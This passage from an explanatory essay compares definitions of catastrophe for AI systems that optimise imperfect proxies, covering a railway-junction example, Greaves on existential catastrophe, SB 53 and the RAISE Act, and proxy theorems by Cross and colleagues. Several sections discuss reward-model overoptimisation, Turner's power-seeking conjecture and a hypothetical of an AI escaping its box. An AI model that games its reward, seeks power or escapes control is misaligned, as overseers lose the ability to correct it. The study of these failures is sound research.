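where the logarithm is to base N and c is a constant that depends on the language. To see why, rank the possible outcomes from the most to the least probable under d. The outcome in place i has a probability of at most 1/i, because i outcomes are at least as probable and the total cannot exceed 1. Anyone can also specify that outcome by giving the program for d and the number i, which takes about log i symbols to write. If d is simple and the outcome has no short description, i must be enormous, and the probability is then tiny.

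A related result extends this to sets of outcomes, such as all the cities the designer would be happy with. If programs of every length rarely output a member of the set, a simple distribution also rarely produces one.

### Why not use an agent with an unrelated goal?

Orthogonal value, which involves no agent, replaced primordial value, the lower reference point that Marklund and colleagues used in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Primordial value assumes a highly capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no information about the designer's preferences or the environment, such as a neural network with random weights. It is the best expected true reward that any such function leads to. The upper reference point, contemporary value, is the best that a policy with no information can achieve, such as an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The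 threshold for catastrophe can lie anywhere from primordial value plus half a standard deviation up to contemporary value. The paper uses this definition in its theorem on how much information a designer must supply.

The idea is natural, since many researchers fear an agent with an arbitrary goal. But Marklund and colleagues now call this kind of definition problematic, because its validity depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. We have to know what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve before we can say what counts as a catastrophe. The definition also risks circularity, because much of the disagreement is about whether such agents would be ruinous. If they turned out to be nearly harmless in some environment, the lower reference point would rise to just under the upper one, and trivial losses would count as catastrophic.

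The earlier definition also fails at the railway junction. Suppose the designer's prior is symmetric, so that the four true utilities could belong to the four settings in any order. An agent that maximises an unrelated reward then has an expected true utility of 0.5, and so does an agent with no information. Primordial and contemporary value are equal. The standard deviation is about 0.34, so the threshold would have to be at least 0.67 and at most 0.5, which is impossible. The definition assumes that ignorant agents are harmless, which is not true at a railway junction.

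### Back to the junction

The newer definition does give an answer there. Suppose the prior is still symmetric, each decision is a complete trajectory, and the dispatchers' habits and the proxy's one mistake depend only on the settings' true utilities. The dispatchers then choose the best setting 60 per cent of the time, whichever it is, and the proxy gives its highest rating to the setting that causes the crash. Baseline value is 0.7746. Every setting has an expected true utility of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.0)/4 = 0.5, so orthogonal value is 0.5, whatever the programming language. The two values differ by 0.2746.

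The table shows when an agent that pursues the proxy crosses each threshold, under the Boltzmann optimiser and under best-of-n sampling.

| Degree η | Threshold on expected true utility | Boltzmann: crossed at about k = | Best-of-n: crossed at n = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline value) | 0.775 | 46 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 0.706 | 51 | 243 |
| 0.5 | 0.637 | 55 | 345 |
| 0.75 | 0.569 | 59 | 459 |
| 1 (orthogonal value) | 0.500 | 62 | 588 |

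These crossing points do not depend on the scale of utility, which is a clear advantage over a fixed τ. If every utility u becomes a·u + b, for any positive a, then baseline value, orthogonal value, performance and any weighted average of the two reference values all change in the same way. Both sides of the rule are multiplied by a and shifted by b, so the inequality holds exactly when it held before. For example, doubling the utilities raises the halfway threshold from 0.637 to 1.275, and the Boltzmann agent still crosses it at about k = 55.

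The definition also gives an awkward result at the junction. An agent that always chooses the third-best setting has an expected true utility of 0.4, which is below orthogonal value. It therefore meets the condition even at η = 1, although its only fault is that one train takes the long way round. Three of the four settings are safe, so an arbitrary choice is not very bad. In Minecraft, nearly every arrangement of blocks is worthless, so orthogonal value is a much more convincing benchmark for ruin. The definition suits large, complicated worlds, which are the ones Marklund and colleagues care about.

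Very bad options can distort this scale too. If the symmetric prior also covered the derailment of the chemical train, worth −9, orthogonal value would fall to −1.4, and the degree of catastrophe of always crashing the two trains would fall from the maximum of 1 to 0.36. But orthogonal value weights each outcome by its probability under the simplest distribution. If the derailment were one setting among a thousand and the others averaged 0.5, it would lower orthogonal value by less than 0.01, whereas the worst attainable value would still be −9.

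### Dependence on the programming language

At the junction and on the grid, symmetry makes the programming language irrelevant. In general it matters, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Marklund and colleagues concede that someone could construct a language in which the best possible Minecraft city has the shortest description of any state, in which case orthogonal value might be excellent. They regard such languages as pathological and expect simple distributions to be catastrophic in Minecraft under all commonly used languages, but they say they do not know whether there is a fundamental reason for this.

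Cross and colleagues meet the same difficulty when they consider how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy. If simpler value functions are more probable, the answer depends on how one measures simplicity, and a suitable choice of universal machine (in effect, a programming language) can make the probability of a given function as large or small as one likes. The problem seems less severe for orthogonal value, because only a language designed to favour good cities would upset the Minecraft argument, and Python was not designed to do that. But the definition still relies on an observation about how ordinary languages behave, rather than on a theorem.

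### When the baseline is poor

The rule is meaningful only if baseline value exceeds orthogonal value, as Marklund and colleagues state. If the order is reversed, the rule can label an improvement catastrophic. With a baseline of 0.3 and an orthogonal value of 0.5, an agent that raises expected true utility from 0.3 to 0.45 would be 0.75-catastrophic. They think the order is reversed only in contrived cases, for instance if human activity steadily made the world worse by the designer's own standards. They may be dismissing the problem too quickly, because the argument that the world suits the designer assumes that the people who shaped it wanted roughly what the designer wants. A designer who cares mostly about farm animals might well doubt that assumption.

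A declining baseline causes a subtler problem. Suppose experienced dispatchers are leaving and, without the agent, expected true utility will fall to 0.55. Baseline value is then only 0.05 above orthogonal value, so an agent that does 0.03 worse than the remaining dispatchers has a degree of catastrophe of 0.6. The same loss would have a degree of 0.11 in normal times. An agent that achieves an expected true utility of 0.6 counts as an improvement, although the same performance would have had a degree of 0.64 before the dispatchers left.

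Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to know. A railway company deciding whether to deploy the agent should compare it with what would happen otherwise, even if that is bad. Passengers who want to know whether the junction is safe should not rely on that comparison, because a crash is just as deadly even if the remaining staff would have caused it anyway. A fixed floor like Peterson's suits their question better, as long as someone has agreed on the scale.

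### Choosing η

The theory does not determine which η to use. A scale of degrees is more informative than a single cut-off, because two people who disagree about where catastrophe begins can still agree that an agent has lost a quarter of the distance. At the junction, the choice of η matters modestly for the Boltzmann agent, which falls from baseline to orthogonal value between k = 46 and k = 62. It matters more under best-of-n sampling, where the same fall takes 438 extra draws.

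The halfway point is also arbitrary, and much smaller degrees can be alarming. An agent might copy the dispatchers except that it crashes the trains in some of the decisions where they would have set aa. Each such crash is a loss of 0.9. A degree of 0.1 is a loss of 0.027, or about 30 extra crashes per thousand decisions, compared with the dispatchers' one per thousand.

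## Is expected value the right quantity, or should the probability of disaster be limited?

A floor on expected true utility can allow unacceptably frequent accidents. If the floor at the junction is 0.3 and an agent sets aa whenever it does not crash the trains, its expected true utility is 0.9 times the share of decisions without a crash. The agent therefore stays above the floor as long as it crashes the trains in fewer than two thirds of its decisions.

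An expected value describes a policy before anyone knows how things will turn out. Philosophers call a judgement made in advance, from probabilities, ex ante, and a judgement of what happened ex post. Cross et al. and Marklund et al. define catastrophe ex ante, whereas Peterson's definition is ex post because it compares the utility of an outcome with a fixed number. On the day when the dispatchers have their one crash in a thousand decisions, their expected true utility is still 0.7746. With a cut-off of 0.1, however, Peterson's definition counts that day's outcome as a catastrophe.

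Anyone choosing a policy has to judge it in advance, but they can judge it by its average outcome or by the chance of a particular kind of event.

### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

Philosophers have discussed the ex ante approach most fully for existential catastrophes, which would ruin the whole future of humanity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, first consider defining these catastrophes as extinction, but find that too narrow. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, prevents rebellion by mass surveillance, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The regime has already done most of the damage before the eruption.

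Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so it covers a takeover by a regime that people have no chance of escaping. It gives no clear answer if they have a slight chance. If that takeover is not a catastrophe, the term excludes exactly the kind of event that people should try to prevent. If it is one and people later escape, the loss was not permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under their definition, the takeover is a catastrophe even if people later escape.

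This definition measures a drop in expected value, whereas a floor sets a minimum level. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If escape then becomes impossible, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because it removes most of the remaining expected value, although the loss is only about a hundredth as large as the first. If people do escape, expected value rises sharply, and they call such an event a "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from Tolkien.

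Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a more exact version. To make sense of a "fraction" of value, she measures from what would happen if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. Write V₀ for the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C for its expected value given the event C, and V_X for its expected value given painless extinction. The event is an existential catastrophe if

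V₀ − V_C > α·(V₀ − V_X),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

The condition can also be written as V_C < α·V_X + (1 − α)·V₀. This is almost the same as the rule that Marklund and colleagues use, except that it uses extinction where theirs uses orthogonal value, so it too works only if the lower reference point is bad. Greaves acknowledges that some people doubt that extinction is bad, for instance because they strongly prioritise reducing suffering or because humans do so much harm to other species. These people would need a different benchmark.

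### Greaves's other choices

Greaves also considers an ex post version, in which an event is an existential catastrophe only if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. People living under a new world dictatorship could then never be sure that a catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still turn out to be short-lived. The ex post version also seems to include too much. Helping someone across the road can affect who is later born, and if this led to a permanent tyranny a century later, the helpful act would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange but not clearly wrong, since nobody could have foreseen it and not helping might equally have led to disaster.

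One could avoid the result by counting only the harm within the event itself, such as the drownings in a tsunami. But most of the harm in an existential catastrophe lies in the long future after it, so this would exclude the standard examples. One could instead count only harm that follows predictably, but this reintroduces probabilities, and Greaves thinks it may be more natural to use expected value from the start.

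An ex ante definition has to specify which probabilities it uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, and Marklund and colleagues use the designer's prior. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, which measure how likely something is given the evaluator's evidence, whether or not the evaluator has worked this out.

If an existential catastrophe is defined by a fall in expected value and the probabilities are evidential, merely learning of a catastrophe can count as one. Suppose that a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and that people still hope to overthrow it until they discover the truth. Conditional on the discovery, the expected value of the future is much lower, so the discovery is an existential catastrophe under a definition that uses ordinary conditional probability, even though it is only news of one. Greaves instead uses counterfactual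 imaging, which means asking what would happen if people made the discovery, holding fixed whatever the discovery does not cause. Finding out that the regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe.

Objective chances avoid the problem in another way, because the chance of recovery was already low before anyone knew. But if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a chance of 1 at the level of particles, and no event could change expected value. The chances would have to come from a coarser theory, like the everyday one in which a fair coin lands heads half the time. Greaves sees no obvious way to choose among coarser theories, which is her main reason for tentatively preferring evidential probabilities.

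Most definitions in the literature refer to lost potential instead of lost expected value. Greaves argues that such definitions either fail or are equivalent to one based on expected value. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow leaves it intact. If it means the value to expect if humanity follows the best possible course, the definition leaves out permanent dictatorships, which worry people because humanity would not follow that course. Weighting each future by its probability solves both problems, and the result is expected value. Greaves adds that the loss must be permanent. Otherwise, a sadist could cause an existential catastrophe by creating an astronomical number of people who were tortured and died within the century, even if life then returned to normal.

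None of this shows that expected value is the right way to judge a risky prospect. Greaves uses it because orthodox decision theory does, and she invites anyone who favours another decision theory to substitute that theory's measure throughout.

### Two measures of the worst outcomes

Two common alternatives concentrate on the bad end of the distribution. A chance constraint limits the probability that utility U falls below a chosen level u:

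P(U < u) ≤ δ.

This does not rank the policies that comply, so designers need a further goal, such as the highest expected utility among them.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction β of outcomes:

CVaR_β = (1/β) · ∫₀^β Q(p) dp.

Here Q(p) is the utility at the upper end of the worst fraction p of the distribution. When there are only a few possible outcomes, one adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst outcome, until the total reaches β, counting only part of the last outcome's probability if necessary. One then averages the utilities of these outcomes, weighted by the probabilities counted. At β = 1 the result is ordinary expected utility.

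Suppose the railway considers replacing the dispatchers with a sharper policy that sets aa in 99 per cent of decisions and bb in the other 1 per cent. A quantiliser that sampled from the top tenth of the dispatchers' choices, ranked by proxy score, would do this. Trains would run faster but crash ten times as often.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Sharper policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true utility | 0.775 | 0.891 | Sharper policy |
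| Probability of utility below 0.3 | 0.1% | 1% | Dispatchers |
| Probability of utility below 0.5 | 15% | 1% | Sharper policy |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 0.36 | 0 | Dispatchers |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 0.396 | 0.81 | Sharper policy |

The worst 1 per cent of the dispatchers' outcomes consists of all their crashes (0.1 per cent, with a utility of 0) and some of the times when they set ba (0.9 per cent, with a utility of 0.4), so its mean utility is 0.36. Under the sharper policy, the worst 1 per cent is all crashes, so its mean utility is 0.

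Which policy these measures favour can depend on their parameters. A cut-off of 0.5 counts late trains as failures along with the crash, so the dispatchers do worse because they make trains late much more often. Conditional value at risk favours the dispatchers only when β is between 0.1 per cent and about 1.7 per cent. Below that range both policies score 0, and above it the sharper policy does better.

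The mean of the worst 1 per cent also reflects how severe the disasters are. If each of the dispatchers' crashes were instead the derailment of the chemical train, worth −9, that mean would drop from 0.36 to −0.54, but their probability of falling below 0.3 would still be 0.1 per cent.

The crash rate can be limited with little loss of expected true utility. Under the Boltzmann optimiser, expected true utility peaks near k = 16, where 0.8 per cent of decisions end in a crash. A limit of 0.5 per cent would stop the agent at about k = 11.5, where expected true utility is 0.887, about 0.002 below the peak. This would avoid three crashes in every thousand decisions. But a limit of 0.1 per cent, the dispatchers' own rate, would rule out any optimisation pressure, because the probability of a crash starts to rise as soon as k does.

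### Is the crash simply undervalued?

Defenders of expected utility can reply that if a crash seems worse than the calculation implies, its utility should be lower than 0, and that this change would address the concern without a new measure.

If the crash at the junction has a utility of c and the other settings stay the same, the expected utility is 0.7746 + 0.001c for the dispatchers and 0.891 + 0.01c for the sharper policy. The two are equal at about c = −12.9, and the dispatchers have the higher expected utility for any lower c.

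In standard decision theory, utilities reflect the gambles that a person would accept, and by that standard a c of −12.9 is mild. Someone who maximised expected utility with that value would accept a risk of about one in 28 of crashing two trains in order to set aa instead of ba, which saves one train a detour. Most people would refuse. With the original c of 0, they would accept a risk of 55 per cent, which is absurd as a description of anyone's attitude to gambles. Someone who would accept a risk of at most one in a million needs a c of about −500,000. On any believable scale, the dispatchers have the higher expected utility as well as the lower crash rate, so the reply succeeds in this example.

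Expected utility also works better than conditional value at risk in one case. Suppose a faulty signal causes a crash in 1 per cent of decisions, whoever runs the junction. The worst 1 per cent of outcomes are then all crashes under both policies, so the policies tie on conditional value at risk, even though the sharper one still causes nearly nine more crashes per thousand decisions. The dispatchers still have higher expected utility for any c below −12.9, because the fault shrinks the difference between the policies by 1 per cent without changing its sign. A chance constraint with a limit of 0.5 per cent would rule out both policies and give no reason to choose either.

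But this reply works only if designers get c roughly right. If they write −10 instead of −1,000, the calculation selects the sharper policy and nothing looks wrong. To limit the crash rate instead, they need only agree on what counts as a crash and how many are tolerable. Choosing that limit involves much the same trade-off, but in units that a railway already records.

When c is very low, tiny probabilities of a crash also determine what the agent should do. If c is −500,000, the agent should make a train late every time to avoid a crash risk of just over one in a million. The railway may well want that, but if utility has no lower limit, the same reasoning applies to risks of one in a trillion. This is the negative counterpart of the Fanaticism that Wilkinson defends.

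Using expected value and limiting the probability of disaster both require evidence about how often crashes happen, and a better scale does not provide it. If decisions are independent, an observer must see about 3,000 of them without a crash to be 95 per cent confident that the crash rate is below one in a thousand.

Changing c also changes the degrees of catastrophe that Marklund and colleagues define. On the original scale, the sharper policy is above baseline value and so has no degree of catastrophe. With c = −500,000 and the symmetric prior, the policy's degree is only about 0.04, even though it crashes the trains ten times as often as the dispatchers do. The degree is this small because orthogonal value corresponds to choosing a setting arbitrarily, which crashes the trains one time in four. Making the utilities more realistic therefore requires reconsidering η too.

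### Losing the ability to get what one wants

In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, calls something a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. He measures this ability by attainable utility, the highest return that an agent could achieve from the present state. An asteroid strike reduces attainable utility for almost every goal, so Turner calls it an objective catastrophe. Other events are catastrophes only for agents with peculiar goals, as one tied shoe would be for an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe.

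Turner thinks people are rarely that easy to ruin. Much of what they value adds up over many places and times, so they can usually build something good if they have resources and control. He therefore expects catastrophe to come mainly from losing control, and conjectures that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives". Control over resources helps with most goals, and an agent that takes it for its own purposes leaves less for everyone else. Turner allows exceptions. If a reward function makes doing nothing the best policy, it is unaligned but harmless, and one that rewards hurting people is ruinous for a reason other than power-seeking.

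Attainable utility resembles the kind of potential that Greaves rejects, because it assumes that the agent acts as well as possible. But Turner calculates it for each agent separately, so a dictatorship is a catastrophe for a subject who cannot get what she wants even by doing everything right. Humanity as a whole might still have a very good future under that dictatorship if everyone, including the dictator, behaved well. In the junction example, the passengers who died have lost all their abilities, while a railway company that can run trains the next day has suffered a bad outcome but kept most of its abilities.

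One commenter on the post objected that the word "catastrophe" hides differences in how bad outcomes are. The commenter imagined that an AI that wants to harm people is probably about to escape, and that someone has a paperclip maximiser (a stock example of an AI with a pointless goal) in a box. The commenter argued that releasing the paperclip maximiser would be better, even though it makes catastrophe almost certain. Turner replied that he never meant a catastrophe to be the worst possible outcome.

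The example is a problem for any rule based only on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the malicious AI has a 90 per cent chance of escaping, and that its escape is worth −1,000, the paperclip maximiser 0 and ordinary life 1. If catastrophe means a utility below 0.5, releasing the paperclip maximiser raises its probability from 90 to 100 per cent. But it also raises expected utility from −899.9 to 0, and the mean of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes from −1,000 to 0.

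Turner has since added a warning to the post that reward functions do not specify an agent's goals, because reward mainly shapes a system during training. This weakens the inference from an unaligned reward function to a system that seeks power, but his definition of catastrophe does not depend on that inference.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have defined catastrophe by harms that a court can count. Under California's SB 53, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. The law took effect in January 2026, according to *United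 States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam's overview of American rules on frontier AI.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definition. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and lawmakers replaced it in 2026. The current text, in *Section 1420 Definitions* (New York State Legislature, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both definitions resemble a chance constraint without a numerical probability limit. They specify precisely how bad the incident must be, but require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves large developers to publish their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose such a risk. It also has an ex post category, the "critical safety incident", which includes harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises.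 A developer must normally report such an incident within 72 hours.

The figure of 50 people was negotiated. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 used a figure of more than 100, and by September 2025 the Assembly was describing a bill with the lower number. Further changes may come, since Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports recommendations from November 2026, which are still proposals, for independent testing and for a state power to order emergency shutdowns.

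Because the laws count deaths and dollars, a court does not have to estimate anyone's utility function. But they do not distinguish between an incident that kills 51 people and one that kills a million. Because the harm must arise from a single incident, they also exclude Stefánsson's hundred road accidents, even if one decision caused all 155 deaths.

New York's definition also restricts how the harm comes about. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault or theft. Suppose that a frontier model runs the junction and crashes two trains, killing 60 people, because it maximises the proxy the railway gave it. The model hasn't helped anyone with a weapon or evaded anyone's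 control, and since it had no aim of killing anyone, a court might well hesitate to equate the crash with murder. An accident caused by a badly chosen objective could therefore fall outside the definition, regardless of how many people it killed.

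## Which imperfect proxies end below the threshold?

Before a badly chosen objective causes an accident, its designers have approved it. Cross and colleagues model this approval as a test of whether the proxy is close enough to true utility. If the proxy passes, researchers deploy an agent that optimises it without limit. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post that presents the same model, compares this process to training from human feedback, which developers do only before release. How strict must the test be to reject every catastrophic proxy?

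### One wrong state

Suppose the world has |X| possible states, each with a true utility from 0 to 1. A proxy passes the test if it disagrees with true utility in at most a share β of the states, counting every state equally. Suppose also that true utility varies between states and is below 1 in all of them. "Catastrophic" without a number means catastrophic at the lowest possible threshold. Under these assumptions, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β ≥ 1/|X|.

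The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/|X|, a proxy that is wrong about even one state fails, so only true utility itself passes, and it is not catastrophic. If β is at least 1/|X|, a proxy can match true utility everywhere except at the worst state, where its value is 1. This proxy passes because it is wrong about only one state. Every other state scores less than 1, so every optimiser ends at the worst state.

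The junction proxy is this construction with four states. It scores aa, ab and ba correctly but scores the crash at 1.0, so it passes any test with β of 1/4 or more. A test with β = 0.24 would reject it, but only by rejecting every proxy that makes any error, even one whose only fault is to score aa at 0.89 instead of 0.9.

Larger railway yards make this harder, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so β has to be below about one in a million. An inspector who drew settings at random, with repeats, would need about 3.1 million draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding a single wrong setting, which would take longer than checking every setting once.

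A catastrophic proxy needs more errors if some states are perfect. When true utility takes at least three different values and m states have a true utility of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β ≥ (m + 1)/|X|. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the proxy can rank the worst state above a perfect one only by scoring the perfect one below 1. It must therefore be wrong about all m perfect states and at least one other, because otherwise the states with intermediate utility would keep their correct scores and outrank the worst state. If aa were worth 1.0, a catastrophic proxy would have to be wrong about two settings, and none could pass with β = 1/4.

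This is only partly reassuring. If aa is worth 1.0 and a proxy's only error is to score the crash at 1.0, the crash ties with aa. The proxy then falls outside the definition, even though some optimisers would crash the trains.

### Thin spikes

In the continuous version of the model, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, which could describe the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True utility and the proxy are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. The test now allows small errors. Researchers draw states from a sampling distribution, and a proxy passes if the probability that it differs from true utility by more than α is less than β.

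Cross and colleagues prove that for every true utility and every positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

In a one-dimensional example, true utility is x, so 0 is the worst state and 1 the best, and the researchers sample uniformly with α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. The proxy starts as a copy of true utility, trimmed to stay between 0.005 and 0.995. The test can't detect a change this small, but the trimming leaves no state with a score of 1. A spike of width 0.0003 is then added at x = 0, rising to a score of 1. The proxy must also reach 0 somewhere, so it has a dip of width 0.0006 at another point. Together the spike and dip cover 0.0009 of the line, which is less than β, so the proxy passes. But the worst state is now the only one with the top score, so every optimiser concentrates there.

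A thin spike takes a lot of optimisation pressure to find. Starting from the uniform distribution, the Boltzmann optimiser puts half the probability on the spike at about k = 2,100. But making β, the spike and the dip a thousand times smaller raises that figure only to about 3,600, so a much stricter test adds fairly little safety against this construction.

The large loss comes from the exceptions, the states where the proxy is allowed to differ from true utility by more than α. Suppose instead that the proxy were within α of true utility at every state. The state that maximises the proxy would then have a true utility of at least its proxy score minus α. Its proxy score is at least that of the truly best state, which is at least the best true utility minus α. The regret is therefore at most 2α, or 0.02 in the example. However, nobody can check the proxy's error at every point of a continuous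 world.

The construction also needs arbitrarily steep spikes. Suppose neither function could change by more than 0.01 over a distance of 0.001, where distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate. A catastrophic proxy must score 1 at a state worth 0, so in one dimension it would be wrong by more than 0.01 over a stretch of at least 0.0495 beside that state. A uniform test with β = 0.04 would catch it. Limited steepness gives much weaker protection in ten dimensions, because the wrong region could be as small as a cube with sides of 0.0495, and the same argument then requires a β of about one in 11 trillion.

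The theorem assumes that the sampling distribution has a density, so a small enough region has arbitrarily low probability. If researchers knew the single worst state and always tested it, no proxy could pass while scoring that state at 1. But they would miss a spike in the proxy right beside it, where true utility is barely above 0, so catastrophic proxies would still exist for every threshold above 0.

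### Low error on the data, high regret in use

Developers usually judge a reward model, the learned score that a system optimises, by its average error on examples of the system's earlier behaviour. This measure has the same weakness. The junction proxy is wrong only about the crash, where its error is 1, so its average error equals the probability of a crash. That probability is 0.1 per cent while the dispatchers are in charge and 97.3 per cent once the Boltzmann optimiser reaches k = 100.

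In a finite world, a small enough average error does rule out the crash, but how small depends on how rare the crash is in the data. For the crash to match aa, the proxy must score it at 0.9 or more, which means an average error of at least 0.0009 on data from the original dispatchers. On data from the dispatchers who crash once in a million decisions, the minimum is only 0.0000009. Ruling out the crash therefore requires a more accurate reward model when the data comes from more careful dispatchers.

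*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that developers train reward models on reference data, but the models need to be accurate on whatever the optimised policy produces. The usual error measure therefore does not match how the models are used.

One response to an imperfect proxy is to keep retraining it. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs becomes statistically inconsistent as the policy changes, so more data of the same kind would not correct it. The paper proposes refitting the model during training and weighting each example by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the starting policy was. In experiments on summarisation and chatbots, refitting at intervals significantly outperformed the baseline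 methods.

At the junction with k = 100, a recorded crash would count about 973 times as much as before. But weighting works only on recorded examples, and a sample of a thousand decisions by the original dispatchers has a 37 per cent chance of containing no crash.

### Proxies that leave something out

None of these tests accounts for where errors come from. An obvious source is that designers cannot measure everything they care about, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build their model around this. In their model, every attribute of the world is good, all attributes compete for limited resources, each has a lowest possible level, and the proxy includes only some of them. If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of the missing attributes a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy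 includes, and score higher.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which true utility is the sum of happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. A robot whose proxy counts only happiness ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is about 4.25. That is a loss if x and y both started at 3 (a total of 6), but a small gain if both started at 2 (a total of 4), even though no beauty is left.

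The loss is limited because beauty cannot fall any further. If it could fall to −10, the robot would push it there for a tiny gain in happiness, and true utility would end at −5.68.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalise this case. For each utility level u, they consider the set of states worth at least u that resources allow, ignoring the attributes' lower bounds. Their condition is that this set is compact for every u, which loosely means that going far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or makes the world worth less than u. If the condition holds, then for every incomplete proxy and every u, optimisation drives true utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this does not happen.

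Diminishing returns are one reason compactness might hold, because each further gain in one attribute eventually requires giving up more than it is worth. Neth gives an example without diminishing returns. If resources limit x + y to at most 5 and true utility is x + 2y, a proxy that counts only y does no harm. Each unit of x given up allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so true utility rises with the proxy.

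Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, for two reasons. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees ruin only if some attribute can fall low enough, and perhaps none can. It is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest value, such as any scale from 0 to 1, even though proxies clearly can fail on such scales.

He proposes two conditions instead:

- Minimal Balance: in every state that maximises true utility, some omitted attribute is above its lowest level.
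- Actual Balance: some omitted attribute is above its lowest level today, and every feasible state in which it is at its lowest is worse than today.

Minimal Balance implies that a robot that maximises the proxy does not reach the best state, so its regret is positive. Actual Balance implies that the robot makes things worse than they were. With happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds if both start at 3 but fails if both start at 2.

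Neither condition establishes a catastrophe, but Actual Balance is easy to adapt. If every feasible state with some omitted attribute at its lowest is worth τ or less, then a robot that settles at the proxy's maximum ends at τ or below. To apply this, designers need to know how bad the world would be without the omitted attribute, which is obvious for breathable air but much less so for the diversity of recommended videos.

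Some of the conclusion is built into the assumptions. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper wrote that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work". If every attribute uses up resources, the robot has a reason to reduce any attribute the proxy omits, because doing so frees resources for the attributes it includes. The robot would have no such reason to reduce an omitted attribute that took no resources to preserve.

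### Proxies that count everything

Neth points out that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than true utility, so adding the missing attributes to a proxy may not fix it. For example, designers who know that happiness and beauty both matter, but not how much, might add them up. The original model does not cover proxies like this.

Cross and colleagues study what they call tradeoff proxies. Like true utility, these proxies are continuous and increase with every attribute, but they may trade attributes off at different rates. The set of feasible attribute combinations is bounded, and its frontier consists of the combinations, including limiting cases, where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. Cross and colleagues prove that some tradeoff proxy is catastrophic at τ exactly when some point on the frontier has a true utility of τ or less.

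A tradeoff proxy always has its maximum on the frontier, since at any other point more of everything is possible and would score higher. If the proxy is catastrophic at τ, its maximum is worth τ or less, so the frontier must contain such a point. Conversely, for any point on the frontier, Cross and colleagues construct a proxy whose only maximum is there. If that point is worth τ or less, the proxy is catastrophic at τ.

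Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It has accurate data on both. Even so, under some tradeoff proxy, the best outcome is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely.

Suppose happiness is worth three times as much as beauty, so that true utility is 3x + y. With the same resources as before, the best attainable value is 14.04. The worst point on the frontier has no happiness and a beauty of 4.25, which gives a true utility of 4.25. A tradeoff proxy can therefore be catastrophic at a threshold of 4.25, about 30 per cent of the best value, but not at any lower threshold. The theorem also guarantees that any proxy that counts both attributes, however crudely, achieves a true utility of at least 4.25 in the limit.

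A proxy can be catastrophic at the lowest threshold only if some frontier point is the worst feasible state by people's own values. No other feasible state can then have less of one attribute than that point and no more of any other, because that state would be worse. Cross and colleagues show that some feasible regions, such as a tilted rhombus, allow such a proxy, but they do not consider these regions very natural. Other regions have no partly catastrophic tradeoff proxies. For example, if happiness and beauty did not compete, one state would have the most of both, and every tradeoff proxy would lead to it.

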